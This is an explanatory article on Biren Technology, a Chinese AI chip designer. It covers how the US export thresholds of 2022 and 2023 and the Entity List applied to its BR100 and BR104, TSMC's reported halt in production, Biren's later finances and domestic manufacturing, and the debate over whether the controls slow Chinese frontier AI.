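# Biren Technology and the debate over AI chip export controls

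## What is Biren, and why did TSMC stop making its chips in 2022?

Biren Technology is a Shanghai company that designs AI chips, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models. *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong* (Cha and Li, 2026) reports that Zhang Wen, a former president of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, founded it in 2019. Its products are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple multiplications and additions at once. Computer graphics and neural networks both need this kind of arithmetic, which is how Nvidia, the American GPU company, came to lead the market in AI hardware.

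Biren is a fabless company, meaning it designs chips but owns no factory to make them. It pays a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, to produce them. Nvidia works the same way, and in 2022 both companies relied on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry.

In October 2022 the US government published an export rule that restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and later that month TSMC reportedly stopped producing Biren's. A year later the government put Biren itself on a trade blacklist. Biren listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Analysts cite this history both to argue that the US controls work and to argue that they fail. How to interpret it depends largely on whether the 2022 rule actually prohibited Biren's chips, which is less clear than TSMC's reported halt suggests.

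### The BR100 and the BR104

Many of Biren's engineers came from major Western firms, including a large part of Nvidia's former Shanghai staff, according to SemiAnalysis' October 2022 newsletter article *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*. One Nvidia employee told the newsletter that Biren threatened Nvidia's lead in AI training more than Intel or AMD did. Biren's investors included IDG Capital and Walden International, and earlier in 2022 the company was seeking new funds at a valuation of $2.7 billion, Bloomberg reported.

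In August 2022 Biren presented its flagship chip, the BR100, which consists of two pieces of silicon (dies) in one package. Chips and Cheese's *Hot Chips 34* (2022), a technical write-up of the presentation, reports that each die measures 537 square millimetres, has 38.5 billion transistors and is made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process. TSMC's packaging connects the dies to each other and to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply them with data. In its slides for Hot Chips, an annual chip-design conference, Biren explained that it used two dies because together they can hold more transistors than the printing equipment allows in one pass, and because smaller dies have fewer defects.

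Three connections matter for what follows:

- The two dies exchange data with each other at 896 gigabytes per second (GB/s).
- Eight links, which Biren calls BLink, connect the BR100 to other GPUs at 64 GB/s each, or 512 GB/s in all.
- A connection to the host computer, through the PCIe and CXL standards, adds 128 GB/s.

The smaller product, the BR104, is a plug-in card with a single die and half the computing power and BLink capacity of the BR100. Both products use the same die design. Biren's slide had the heading "One tapeout, multiple products" (a tapeout is the finished design that goes to the foundry). A halt in production of the die would therefore stop both products.

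### What the 2022 rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, released its rule on 7 October 2022. The chip restrictions took effect two weeks later. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, explained the policy change behind the rule. The United States had previously tried to keep a relative advantage in technologies such as advanced logic chips, but would now try to keep as large a lead as possible.

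An ordinary US export control would not cover a chip shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai, because the chip never passes through the United States. BIS covered such chips by using the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with certain US technology or software, or in plants that depend on equipment derived from them. Advanced foundries, including TSMC, rely on American tools. The 2022 version of the rule applied when the product was a sufficiently powerful chip and the manufacturer knew it was bound for China. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that a Chinese designer that had used American design software also needed a licence to send the design of such a chip abroad. BIS would presume against granting most licences.

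"Sufficiently powerful" had a precise meaning. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence only if it met both of two tests:

1. Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
2. Its total rate of data transfer in and out, leaving aside traffic with volatile memory, came to 600 GB/s or more.

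The second test existed because training a large model means spreading the work over many chips, which must constantly exchange results. A fast chip with slow connections is less useful for that job.

### Working out the sums

Performance is the easier of the two criteria to assess, and both Biren chips exceed the threshold. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, so multiplying speed by bit length puts different formats on one scale. According to launch specifications published by Wccftech, the BR100 peaks at 2,048 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 2,048 × 8 = 16,384, more than three times the threshold. Its 16-bit peak of 1,024 trillion gives the same score. The one-die BR104 scores 8,192, which is still well over the threshold.

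Whether the export controls covered the BR100 therefore depended on its data transfer rate. That rate included the chip's eight BLink connections and its host connection, but not the traffic with its own HBM, which was about 1,640 GB/s.

| Configuration | Operations × bit length (threshold 4,800) | Data transfer in GB/s (threshold 600) | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR100 with eight links | 16,384 | 512 + 128 = 640 | Yes |
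| BR100 with seven links | 16,384 | 448 + 128 = 576 | No |
| BR104 | 8,192 | 256 + 128 = 384 | No |
| One die, counting the link between dies | 8,192 | 896 + 256 + 128 = 1,280 | Yes |

As launched, the BR100 exceeded the limit by 40 GB/s. Removing one link put it 24 GB/s under. According to SemiAnalysis, Biren cut the number of links from eight to seven after the rule came out and updated its website.

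Whether the cut was enough depends on two provisions of the rule as well as the figures in the table. BIS covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the stated transfer rate. If Biren had only switched off the eighth link in software, the chip could still have been programmed to reach 640 GB/s and would still have needed a licence. If it had disabled the link permanently, the lower figure would stand. BIS also assumed the transfer rate to be the highest value that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, and Biren had been advertising eight links since August. The technical note that contains this provision does not cover what happens when a company revises its brochure downwards.

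The link between the two dies, in the bottom row, runs at 896 GB/s, which exceeds the 600 GB/s limit by itself. Whether it counts depends on the meaning of "integrated circuit", because the rule measured transfers to and from other "integrated circuits". If each die is an integrated circuit, the link counts, and cutting BLink's bandwidth could not bring the chip under the limit. If the whole package is one integrated circuit, the link is internal wiring and doesn't count. SemiAnalysis complained at the time that BIS had not specified which it meant. CSET later wrote that the rule applies at the highest level of integration, so that the dies in a package count together, and that this had been the position since October 2022. CSET was writing mainly about processing performance, but if the same reasoning holds for data transfer, the link between the dies doesn't count and the BR100 with seven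 links was legal to make.

The BR104 looks even safer. It has only one die, so the link built into the silicon for connecting to a second die is inactive. The card would exceed 600 GB/s only if that link were counted.

### Three accounts of October 2022

On Friday 21 October, the day the chip controls took effect, Bloomberg reported that Biren believed its chips were outside the rule. It cited people with direct knowledge, one of whom said that TSMC had reviewed the designs with Biren and reached the same conclusion. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein, led by Mark Li, agreed that the BR100 was "fortunately just below the threshold". Bloomberg's report does not include the calculation behind that conclusion. The conclusion is consistent with the seven-link total of 576 GB/s, but also with a count of all eight links that left out the host connection (512 GB/s).

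Within days, Bloomberg's *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (2022) reported that TSMC had suspended production for Biren. Its one unnamed source said that TSMC had not concluded whether the chips met the threshold, but had decided to stop supplying Biren for the time being. This is hard to reconcile with the first report. TSMC may have reconsidered over the weekend, or the earlier source may have overstated how settled the matter was. On the record, TSMC said only that it complied with all relevant rules. BIS declined to comment on individual companies.

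SemiAnalysis rejected the first Bloomberg story. It said the BR100 was well above the threshold and that Biren was "attempting to evade" the sanctions by changing the specification. Among its evidence, it cited a conversation before the rule in which a Biren employee described plans to use all eight links. It added that the US government could not check whether the eighth link was actually disabled. It also wanted the BR104 restricted, arguing in part that others could rework permitted parts into restricted ones after delivery.

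Some of this is an argument about what the rule should have covered, and should not count as evidence of what it did cover. The word "evade" also needs care, because designing a product to fall below a published threshold is lawful. Nvidia did this in the same period, and CSET describes its reduced chips for the Chinese market as legally developed. Biren's case would differ from Nvidia's if the link on its chip only appeared to be disabled. SemiAnalysis did not show that this was so, only that outsiders could not rule it out.

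On the published numbers, the BR100 of August 2022 needed a licence, the seven-link version probably did not (if the cut was permanent), and the BR104 very likely did not. TSMC reportedly stopped work for Biren anyway. Bloomberg's source said the reason was publicly available information that Biren's products outperformed Nvidia's A100, a chip that the rule had barred from China. This is a weak reading of the rule, because outperforming the A100 bears only on the first of the two tests, but stopping makes sense as a commercial precaution. CSET explains that a foundry is liable for violations it has knowledge of, and that one employee's knowledge counts as the firm's. It adds that foundries cannot screen incoming design files for performance, so they depend largely on what customers tell them. As a result, they often go well beyond the text of the regulations. TSMC also stood to lose little,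 since Bernstein put the effect of all the new controls at 0.4% of its 2023 sales.

If the anonymous accounts are right, TSMC stopped making Biren's chips because it was unwilling to find out whether the rule prohibited them. Biren may therefore not be a clear example of a company that the 2022 thresholds stopped. The accounts are very uncertain, however, because almost everything known about TSMC's reasoning comes from one unnamed person.

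About a week after the halt, Tom's Hardware's *China's Largest GPU Developer Slashes Headcount Due to U.S. Sanctions* relayed a Taiwanese news report that Biren planned to lay off a third of its staff. The sourcing is no better here, since the Taiwanese outlet cited people familiar with the matter. The report describes planned layoffs and does not establish how many people left.

### October 2023: new thresholds and the Entity List

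A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old pair of chip tests with new measures. Companies had kept their chips' processing performance and reduced connection speed, and the agency had concluded that some of the resulting chips were nearly as good as restricted ones for training AI models. Nvidia's A800, made for China, had the same processing score as the A100 (4,992).

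Total processing performance (TPP) is close to the old performance score. It is trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length, added up over the whole chip. The official formula counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations, as the industry does, so the result matches the usual data-sheet figure. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. A data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its TPP was 4,800 or more, or if its TPP was 1,600 or more and its performance density was at least 5.92. BIS added the density measure to stop buyers from simply combining a larger number of small, efficient chips.

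The document is inconsistent about the connection test. BIS wrote in reply to a public comment that it was retaining the transfer-rate parameter in the revised entry, but the revised entry does not contain it. The parameter remains only in a separate entry for less powerful chips, which are under much lighter controls. Exporters have to follow the regulatory text rather than the reply, and CSET also reads the 2023 rule as having removed the test.

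Without that test, Biren's seventh and eighth links no longer mattered. The BR100 has a TPP of 16,384, and dividing by its area of 1,074 square millimetres gives a density of 15.26. *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023) reports the same density, and puts the A100's density at 6.04 and the TPP of the H100, Nvidia's newer chip, at 15,832. The BR100's TPP is higher than the H100's, but TPP is a theoretical peak taken from the manufacturer's claims, not a measurement of useful work. The BR104, with half the performance on half the silicon, has a TPP of 8,192 and the same density as the BR100. Both Biren chips exceed the first threshold, so the density test is unnecessary.

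The new rule also left far less room for trimming. BIS had created a lighter tier, with a duty of advance notification, for chips just below the licence line. To get out of that tier as well, a BR104 with its existing die would have had to fall to a TPP of roughly 1,700, a cut of nearly four-fifths. In 2022 Biren had needed to give up one link in eight. (BIS has amended the entry since, including in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), so these figures describe the rule as it stood in 2023.)

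The new thresholds mattered little to Biren, because on the same day, 17 October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed the company on its Entity List, a register of organisations that may not receive controlled goods or technology without a licence. BIS's *Entity List Additions* (2023) lists 13 companies, comprising Biren, fellow GPU designer Moore Threads and their subsidiaries. BIS's stated reason was that they develop advanced computing chips, which can provide AI capabilities for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance. It named no particular military customer or sale.

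The entries are marked with footnote 4, which applies a different version of the foreign direct product rule. This version depends on who is involved in the transaction, whereas the 2022 chip controls depended on how powerful the product was. A foundry that uses the relevant American technology needs a licence before it can send chips to Biren, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard advised its clients, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. Making the chips slower or giving them fewer links would not remove the licence requirement. TSMC had suspended production as a precaution in 2022, but there was now a clear legal basis for stopping.

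Biren stayed in business after the designation. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026, after an offering that raised $717 million, and closed their first day up almost 76%, Cha and Li reported. It was the first GPU-focused company to list there. In July 2026, at an AI conference in Shanghai, Biren presented a system design that connects up to 1,024 accelerator cards and uses a newer generation of its chips, the BR2xx, according to Converge Digest (2026).

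## How much does losing TSMC hold back a Chinese chip designer?

A fabless company that loses its foundry keeps its designs but can't simply send them to another foundry. Engineers lay out a chip for one manufacturing process, which determines how small the transistors are, how closely the wires can run and how both behave electrically. Switching foundries means redoing much of that layout, paying for a new set of masks (the stencils that print the circuit) and testing the new chip from scratch. For a large AI chip, this can take a year or more.

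There are also few foundries to move to, because outside China only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make logic chips at 7 nanometres or below. All three depend on equipment from American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so the US government can restrict what they ship under the foreign direct product rule. This makes advanced foundries a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the product. Biren relied on TSMC alone, so one compliance decision by TSMC could stop production of both the BR100 and the BR104.

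### Why a foundry turns down doubtful orders

A foundry has much more to lose from accepting a doubtful order than from refusing it. US law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an unlawful export. Suppose a $100 million order would earn the foundry $50 million in gross profit, and let *p* be the probability that BIS later finds the order unlawful and imposes the full fine. The expected gain in millions of dollars is 50 − 200*p*, which turns negative once *p* passes 25%. BIS often settles for less than the maximum, which raises the expected gain. But a serious violation could endanger the foundry's access to American tools, and losing that access would cost it far more than a fine.

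Vague wording raises *p* for every chip near the threshold, including chips the rule doesn't cover, so a vague rule can stop more products than it prohibits. TSMC reportedly suspended Biren in 2022 before it had worked out whether the chips met the thresholds, which fits this pattern. TSMC was similarly cautious in November 2026, after BIS tightened the rules for foundries. According to InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), which relays a Nikkei Asia report, TSMC held back some orders from non-Chinese designers as well as Chinese ones while it checked them.

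This kind of caution works only when the foundry has doubts about the order. In the two years after it reportedly suspended Biren, TSMC made a very large number of AI dies for a customer that was apparently passing them to Huawei.

### The Huawei dies

Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company that also designs AI chips, has been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. But in October 2024 the teardown firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

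Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government sources had spoken of more than two million dies. The newsletter SemiAnalysis used its own supply-chain research to estimate the total at about 2.9 million. The two figures are compatible, because the officials' figure is a minimum. The number of finished processors is smaller. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so three million dies would make 1.5 million processors before any losses in packaging.

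In November 2024 TSMC told Chinese customers that it would stop making AI chips for them at 7 nanometres and below. Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had ordered the halt in a letter to the company.

### From trusting the customer to presuming the worst

BIS followed the letter with a general rule in January 2025, known as the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Until then foundries had largely taken the customer's word for a chip's performance. The new rule reversed the burden of proof. If a logic chip used a 16/14-nanometre process or anything finer, or had non-planar transistors, the foundry had to presume that it was a restricted data-centre chip. There were three main ways to overcome the presumption:

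- BIS had approved or authorised the chip's designer, and the designer declared that the chip was below the thresholds.
- The foundry confirmed that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, and the packaging took place outside China.
- A packaging company that BIS had approved confirmed the transistor count.

A foundry can estimate the transistor count from the die's area and the density of its own process, so it no longer had to trust the customer's data sheet. A single BR100 die, with 38.5 billion transistors, would have failed the test. A smaller AI chip could still pass, which may explain why some Chinese AI chip designers reportedly still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until November 2026. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes this claim to a source with direct knowledge, but Reuters could not verify the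 arrangements.

BIS narrowed these options on 19 November 2026, in a rule that also restricts Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains that whether the changes apply to a designer depends on where it or its ultimate parent company is based. 魏 (Wei, 2026), in *流片不确定性升温，国产GPU四小龙股价集体重挫*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that BIS removed both transistor-count routes and left only the declaration by an approved designer. The approved list includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but no mainland Chinese company. Unless an exception applies, an affected Chinese designer now needs an individual licence.

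Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC had halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below until customers obtained licences. It would generally offer Chinese designers only its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC's guidance also called for checks on customers' parent companies, shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes, including for orders through overseas subsidiaries. Unlike a transistor count, these checks could reveal that a customer is ordering through an intermediary. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new rules as applicable.

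The new approach makes it much harder for a disguised AI chip to get through, but it affects many chips that have nothing to do with AI. The 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about a decade old, and Morales (2026) warns in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* that the rule threatens chips for phones, televisions and cars. In 2026 BIS wrote into the rule much of the extra caution that TSMC had exercised on its own in 2022.

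### What the loss cost Biren

Biren's shares fell 24.7% on 25 November 2026 to HK$13.04, a third below their January offering price of HK$19.60. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*, the company responded that it had already switched to domestic alternatives or its own technology. It said Chinese suppliers now manufacture and package its chips.

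This is plausible, because the Entity List had restricted Biren's access to foreign foundries since 2023. *最高跌超85%，国产GPU为何集体下跌？* (2026), an article in the business magazine Caijing, quotes the investor Miao Tianyi making the same point about four companies on the list: Biren, Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads. Miao saw more risk for Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame, which were not on the list and had kept TSMC as an option. The fall in Biren's shares is weak evidence against its reply, because the whole sector fell that day. Wei reports that even the foundry Hua Hong, which could gain orders from the new rule, lost 13.9%. The rule could still hurt Biren indirectly if designers that lose TSMC start competing for the same Chinese production lines.

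It is less clear when Biren stopped using TSMC. Bloomberg's source described a suspension in October 2022. But *壁仞科技港股上市首日飙涨82%，国产GPU赛道价值重估* (2026), a Dolphin Research analysis on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), says that the TSMC route closed after the Entity List designation a year later, and that Biren then moved production to China. The company's own account fits the later date better. Shanghai Biren Technology issued a prospectus for its Hong Kong listing on 22 December 2025. Under the Entity List risk factor, it says that the designated companies stopped buying certain essential items and services from previous suppliers after the designation, but it doesn't name the suppliers. TSMC may therefore have resumed some work for Biren after the 2022 suspension. If it did, the chip thresholds caused only an interruption, and the Entity List caused the lasting damage.

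The prospectus also gives the best available evidence of what happened to the business:

| RMB million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 1,018 | 886 | 827 | 572 |
| Net loss | 1,474 | 1,744 | 1,538 | 1,601 |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,038 | 1,051 | 767 | 552 |
| Total purchases (derived from supplier shares) | about 640 | about 510 | about 510 | about 880 |
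| Largest supplier's share of purchases | 20.0% | 19.6% | 32.0% | 34.9% |

Biren's research spending fell by 19% between 2022 and 2024. Losing TSMC may have forced the company to economise, but spending could also have fallen because Biren had finished its first generation of chips. The prospectus describes 2022 to 2024 as the end of a major development cycle. Even if the controls slowed research in those years, they did not end it. Spending rose 44% in the first half of 2025 compared with the same period a year earlier, and Biren said it expected higher research costs that year mainly because of work towards the tapeout of its next generation of chips, including one called the BR20X.

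Biren's net losses are a poor guide to the damage. More than RMB 1 billion of the loss in the first half of 2025 came from an accounting charge on shares that investors could require Biren to buy back, which the adjusted figures exclude. A "special loss on certain assets" of RMB 108.7 million, which appears only in 2023, looks more relevant. It may be connected to the Entity List, perhaps through equipment or prepayments that Biren could no longer use, but this is a guess based on the timing, since the summary accounts give no cause. Biren could still lawfully keep and use controlled items that it had obtained before the designation.

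Biren's recovery is clearest in its purchases. In the first half of 2025 it bought more than in any of the three previous full years, and its inventories rose by RMB 448 million. It had evidently found companies willing to supply it, though the largest supplier's share of its purchases grew from a fifth to over a third.

Biren told investors in its prospectus that domestic substitutes had not materially harmed its products' performance or its research. A prospectus carries legal liability for false statements, but it is also meant to sell shares, and Biren's product list casts some doubt on the claim. The company developed two first-generation chips, the BR106 and the BR110, then made the BR166 by packaging two BR106 dies together. Dolphin Research says that all three products on sale are based on development work from 2022. It adds that competitors have overtaken the BR166 in memory, connections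 and number formats, and that the chip does not directly support the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point arithmetic that makes AI models cheaper to run.

### Who makes the chips now

The prospectus describes Biren's suppliers as mainly raw-material companies and contract manufacturers in China, and its summary does not name the foundry or the process. Dolphin Research says only two Chinese foundries can supply advanced capacity: SMIC, the country's largest, and Hua Hong, which owns shares in Biren. It adds that Biren already has access to some of this capacity and is preparing to use Hua Hong as part of a two-line plan, but that Hua Hong's 7-nanometre process is still building up to volume production. SMIC most likely makes Biren's current chips on a 7-nanometre-class process, though Biren's statements do not confirm this.

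The foreign direct product rule may also cover Chinese foundries, because they own American equipment. Biren's US lawyers concluded that its manufacturing arrangements comply with US law. In any case, the threat of US penalties deters these foundries much less than it deters TSMC, because SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020 and US officials cannot easily inspect a factory in Shanghai.

Chinese foundries are also worse at making such chips. The most precise printing machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and their only maker, the Dutch company ASML, cannot sell them to China. SMIC and Hua Hong have to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and makes misalignment and defects more likely.

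A higher defect rate reduces the yield (the share of dies that work) most for large dies. In a simple model, the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. For a die the size of the BR100's, 5.37 square centimetres, the yield is 58% if D is 0.1, but only 20% if D is 0.3. At the higher defect rate, a phone chip of one square centimetre would still have a yield of 74%. These defect rates are illustrative, and designers can rescue some faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts, but the model helps explain how a foundry can make phone chips profitably and still struggle with AI chips. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of close to 40% for Huawei's latest AI chips, up from about 20% a year earlier. Dolphin Research calls the yield of Hua Hong's newer process low, without giving a figure,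 and names it as the main limit on Biren's shipments in the short term.

### Memory and total supply

For most AI work, a die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. A company can finish only as many accelerators as its scarcest input allows, whether that is working dies, HBM stacks or packaging capacity. SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that HBM had become the bottleneck for Huawei. Three foreign companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate HBM production, and the United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. If HBM is the scarcest input, better yields at SMIC would not by themselves produce many more AI chips.

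The shortage had not eased a year later. 金融界's *港股异动* (2026), a Chinese market report from September, cites the brokerage Daiwa as describing a severe lack of HBM in China. Daiwa believed Biren would receive capacity from an HBM supplier, giving it an advantage over competitors. The report does not name the supplier, so this is only a broker's expectation.

Dolphin Research estimates that China needs about 4.2 million AI chips in 2026 and that supply will reach only 2.6 million. It expects the gap to close in 2028 or 2029. Wei reports figures from the market researcher IDC showing that 2.008 million accelerator cards shipped in China in the first half of 2026, 34% of them from Nvidia. The other 1.33 million would come to about 2.65 million over a full year, which is close to Dolphin Research's supply estimate if that estimate counts only domestic supply.

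This shortage both helps and hurts Biren. According to Dolphin Research, any Chinese designer that can deliver in volume will find buyers, even with an ageing product. Dolphin also says that quotas for advanced capacity depend more on strategic priorities than on price, which favours Biren because the city of Shanghai backs it. But a fund manager told Caijing that foundries have had to serve the leading designers first, which pushed some second-tier companies to manufacture abroad. As that option closes, more companies will compete for the same quotas.

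The BR20X will be the clearest test of how far Biren has recovered. In October 2026 the company said the chip had passed its start-up tests and that it expected to send out samples and begin volume production over the next several quarters, according to *壁仞科技新一代产品BR20X成功点亮 客户送样及商业化量产在即* (2026) on the financial site 东方财富网 (Eastmoney). By late November several customers were testing the chip, and a Biren representative said its measured performance matched that of Nvidia's H200, as 新浪科技's *壁仞科技回应股价下挫* (2026) reports.

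Nvidia's H200, which began shipping in 2024, has the same processor as the H100 of 2022, with more and faster memory. On paper, Biren's BR100 exceeded the H100's peak computing power when Biren presented it in August 2022. If Biren's claim holds, the company will have spent four years returning to roughly the computing power it had advertised before the controls, this time with more memory and a Chinese manufacturer. Losing TSMC doesn't explain all of that delay, since key co-founders also left during the period and peak figures can overstate the performance of a chip that customers have never used at scale. Dolphin Research expects the number of BR20X chips Biren can deliver to depend mainly on the yield of the new production line.

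## Does Biren's record show that the controls slow Chinese frontier AI?

People who cite Biren in the export-control debate usually care about something larger, namely whether the controls hold back frontier AI in China (the most capable general models at a given time). Getting from Biren to that conclusion takes three claims:

1. The controls slowed Biren down.
2. As a result, China had less compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models.
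3. The shortage of compute slowed China's frontier models.

Setbacks at Biren would not by themselves show that the controls slow Chinese frontier AI. The controls can delay a chip designer by years without causing a shortage if its customers can buy from Nvidia instead. Even a shortage of chips inside China need not hold back a lab that rents them abroad.

### Biren's sales

Biren had almost no sales for the October 2022 rule to interrupt. The table gives its revenue in millions of renminbi. Figures marked "about" are rounded, converted from dollars or calculated from the other figures.

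| Year | First half | Second half | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | – | 0.5 |
| 2023 | – | – | 62.0 |
| 2024 | about 39 | about 298 | 336.8 |
| 2025 | about 59 | about 980 | about 1,040 |
| 2026 | 1,236 | – | – |

The figures up to mid-2025 come from Biren's prospectus. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth* gives the 2025 total as $154 million, and 凤凰网's *壁仞科技发布2026年上半年财报* (2026) reports the results for the first half of 2026.

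Revenue in that half-year was $183.9 million, up almost 2,000% on a year earlier. Blackwood (2026), in *Biren revenue surges nearly 2,000%*, points out that the increase looks dramatic mainly because Biren started from close to zero. Comparing first halves also makes growth look faster, because Biren made nearly nine-tenths of its 2024 sales in the second half. Second-half sales grew fast too, but much less steeply, with 2025 sales a little over three times those of 2024.

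These sales are a tiny share of the Chinese market. The prospectus forecast that Biren would take 0.2% of a $50.4 billion market in 2025, and reported that two companies had held 94.4% the year before. Actual sales of $154 million would be 0.3% of the forecast market. Tom's Hardware cites the research firm TrendForce as putting the share "below 3%", which is consistent with 0.3%. The two figures may also measure different things. The prospectus measures share by revenue, which gives Nvidia's expensive chips more weight than a count of units would.

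Biren can't have come close to 3% of units either. IDC put the Chinese market at about 4 million AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, and 3% of that is 120,000. If Biren had sold that many, its revenue would have been less than $1,300 per chip, which is far too little for a data-centre product. At an illustrative price of $10,000 a card, it would have sold about 15,000 cards, or 0.4% of the total.

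Losing TSMC almost certainly slowed Biren, which took until 2026 to claim roughly the computing power it had advertised in 2022. But the controls can't be the whole reason for its low sales, because other companies under the same restrictions sold far more. BIS put Moore Threads on the Entity List on the same day as Biren. Moore Threads had revenue of RMB 1,736 million in the first half of 2026, according to *China’s ‘Nvidia alternative’ Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The 147.42% growth rate implies about RMB 700 million a year earlier, twelve times what Biren sold in the same months. Cambricon, also on the list, had revenue of RMB 4.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The comparisons are imperfect because the companies had different products and Cambricon had a head start. Still, a good part of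 Biren's delay may be due to its own problems, such as the departure of key co-founders.

### From one designer to China's supply of compute

If Biren had kept TSMC as its manufacturer, its chips would have added to what Chinese factories could make. Its chips are now made in China, where they take up capacity that other Chinese designers could use. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) lists Biren among seven designers, including Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads, that all depend on N+2, SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process. SMIC has little room to expand this capacity, so making more wafers for Biren means making fewer for Huawei. How well Biren does therefore makes little difference to China's total supply of AI chips.

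Losing TSMC matters much more for the whole group. TrendForce estimates that Cambricon's Siyuan 590, which entered volume production at SMIC in 2024, performs only 15–20% better than the Siyuan 290, which TSMC made in 2021.

Nobody has published the size of the orders that Biren lost at TSMC, but its total purchases in 2022 came to about RMB 640 million (about $95 million). Over the following year, Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia's figure includes some chips with little use in AI, and Biren had planned to grow, so its 2022 purchases may understate its later orders. Even so, a Chinese lab is unlikely to have run short of compute in 2023 because it couldn't buy from Biren, when it could legally buy Nvidia's A800 and H800.

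### Rival verdicts on the controls

Critics who call the controls a failure may mean that they are too loose or too strict. SemiAnalysis argued that they were too loose. In 2022 it used Biren to argue that the rules had many loopholes. A year later, in the same newsletter, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) concluded in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the controls were failing. They pointed to the A800 and H800, the American and European equipment that SMIC could still import, and the 7-nanometre phone chip that SMIC had just made for Huawei. They proposed a much wider ban on equipment, parts and chemicals.

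Patel and colleagues also predicted that within two years Biren, Huawei and several others would "easily" deliver chips as good as Nvidia's A100, made at SMIC in significant volumes. This was wrong for Biren, whose sales in the first half of 2025 amounted to fewer than a thousand cards if each sold for $10,000. It was closer for Huawei. IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in 2025, though the dies that TSMC unknowingly made for Huawei may account for many of them. Patel and colleagues also expected several Chinese firms to be able to train models better than GPT-4 in 2024. This came true even though the prediction about Biren did not. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, trained such a model by the end of that year, using Nvidia chips.

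*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a May 2025 report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, takes the opposite view. It argues that the sales bans backfire because Nvidia loses revenue that it would have spent on its next generation of chips, and Chinese designers gain customers who would otherwise have bought American chips. ITIF mentions Biren once, listing it with MetaX and Enflame among the companies "designing AI chips" as evidence that China is closing the gap. It gives no sales or performance figures for any of them. Biren had been designing AI chips since 2019, so this shows only that the controls had not put the company out of business.

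ITIF's technical case is also weak. ITIF describes the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia made for China, as comparable to the H100. But *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the H200 at more than six times the H20's processing power, and the H200 has the same processor as the H100.

McGuire uses Huawei's chips to argue that Chinese chips are falling further behind and that the controls should stay. The best American AI chips had about five times the processing performance of Huawei's best, and Nvidia's and Huawei's product plans implied that the gap would grow to seventeen times by 2027. Making more chips would not make up for this. Even if Huawei made two million in 2026, it would produce only about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia.

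Later data broadly support this. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). That pace is a little above McGuire's middle scenario of one million for the year and well below two million. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese makers together will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026 and hold only about 13% of the world market.

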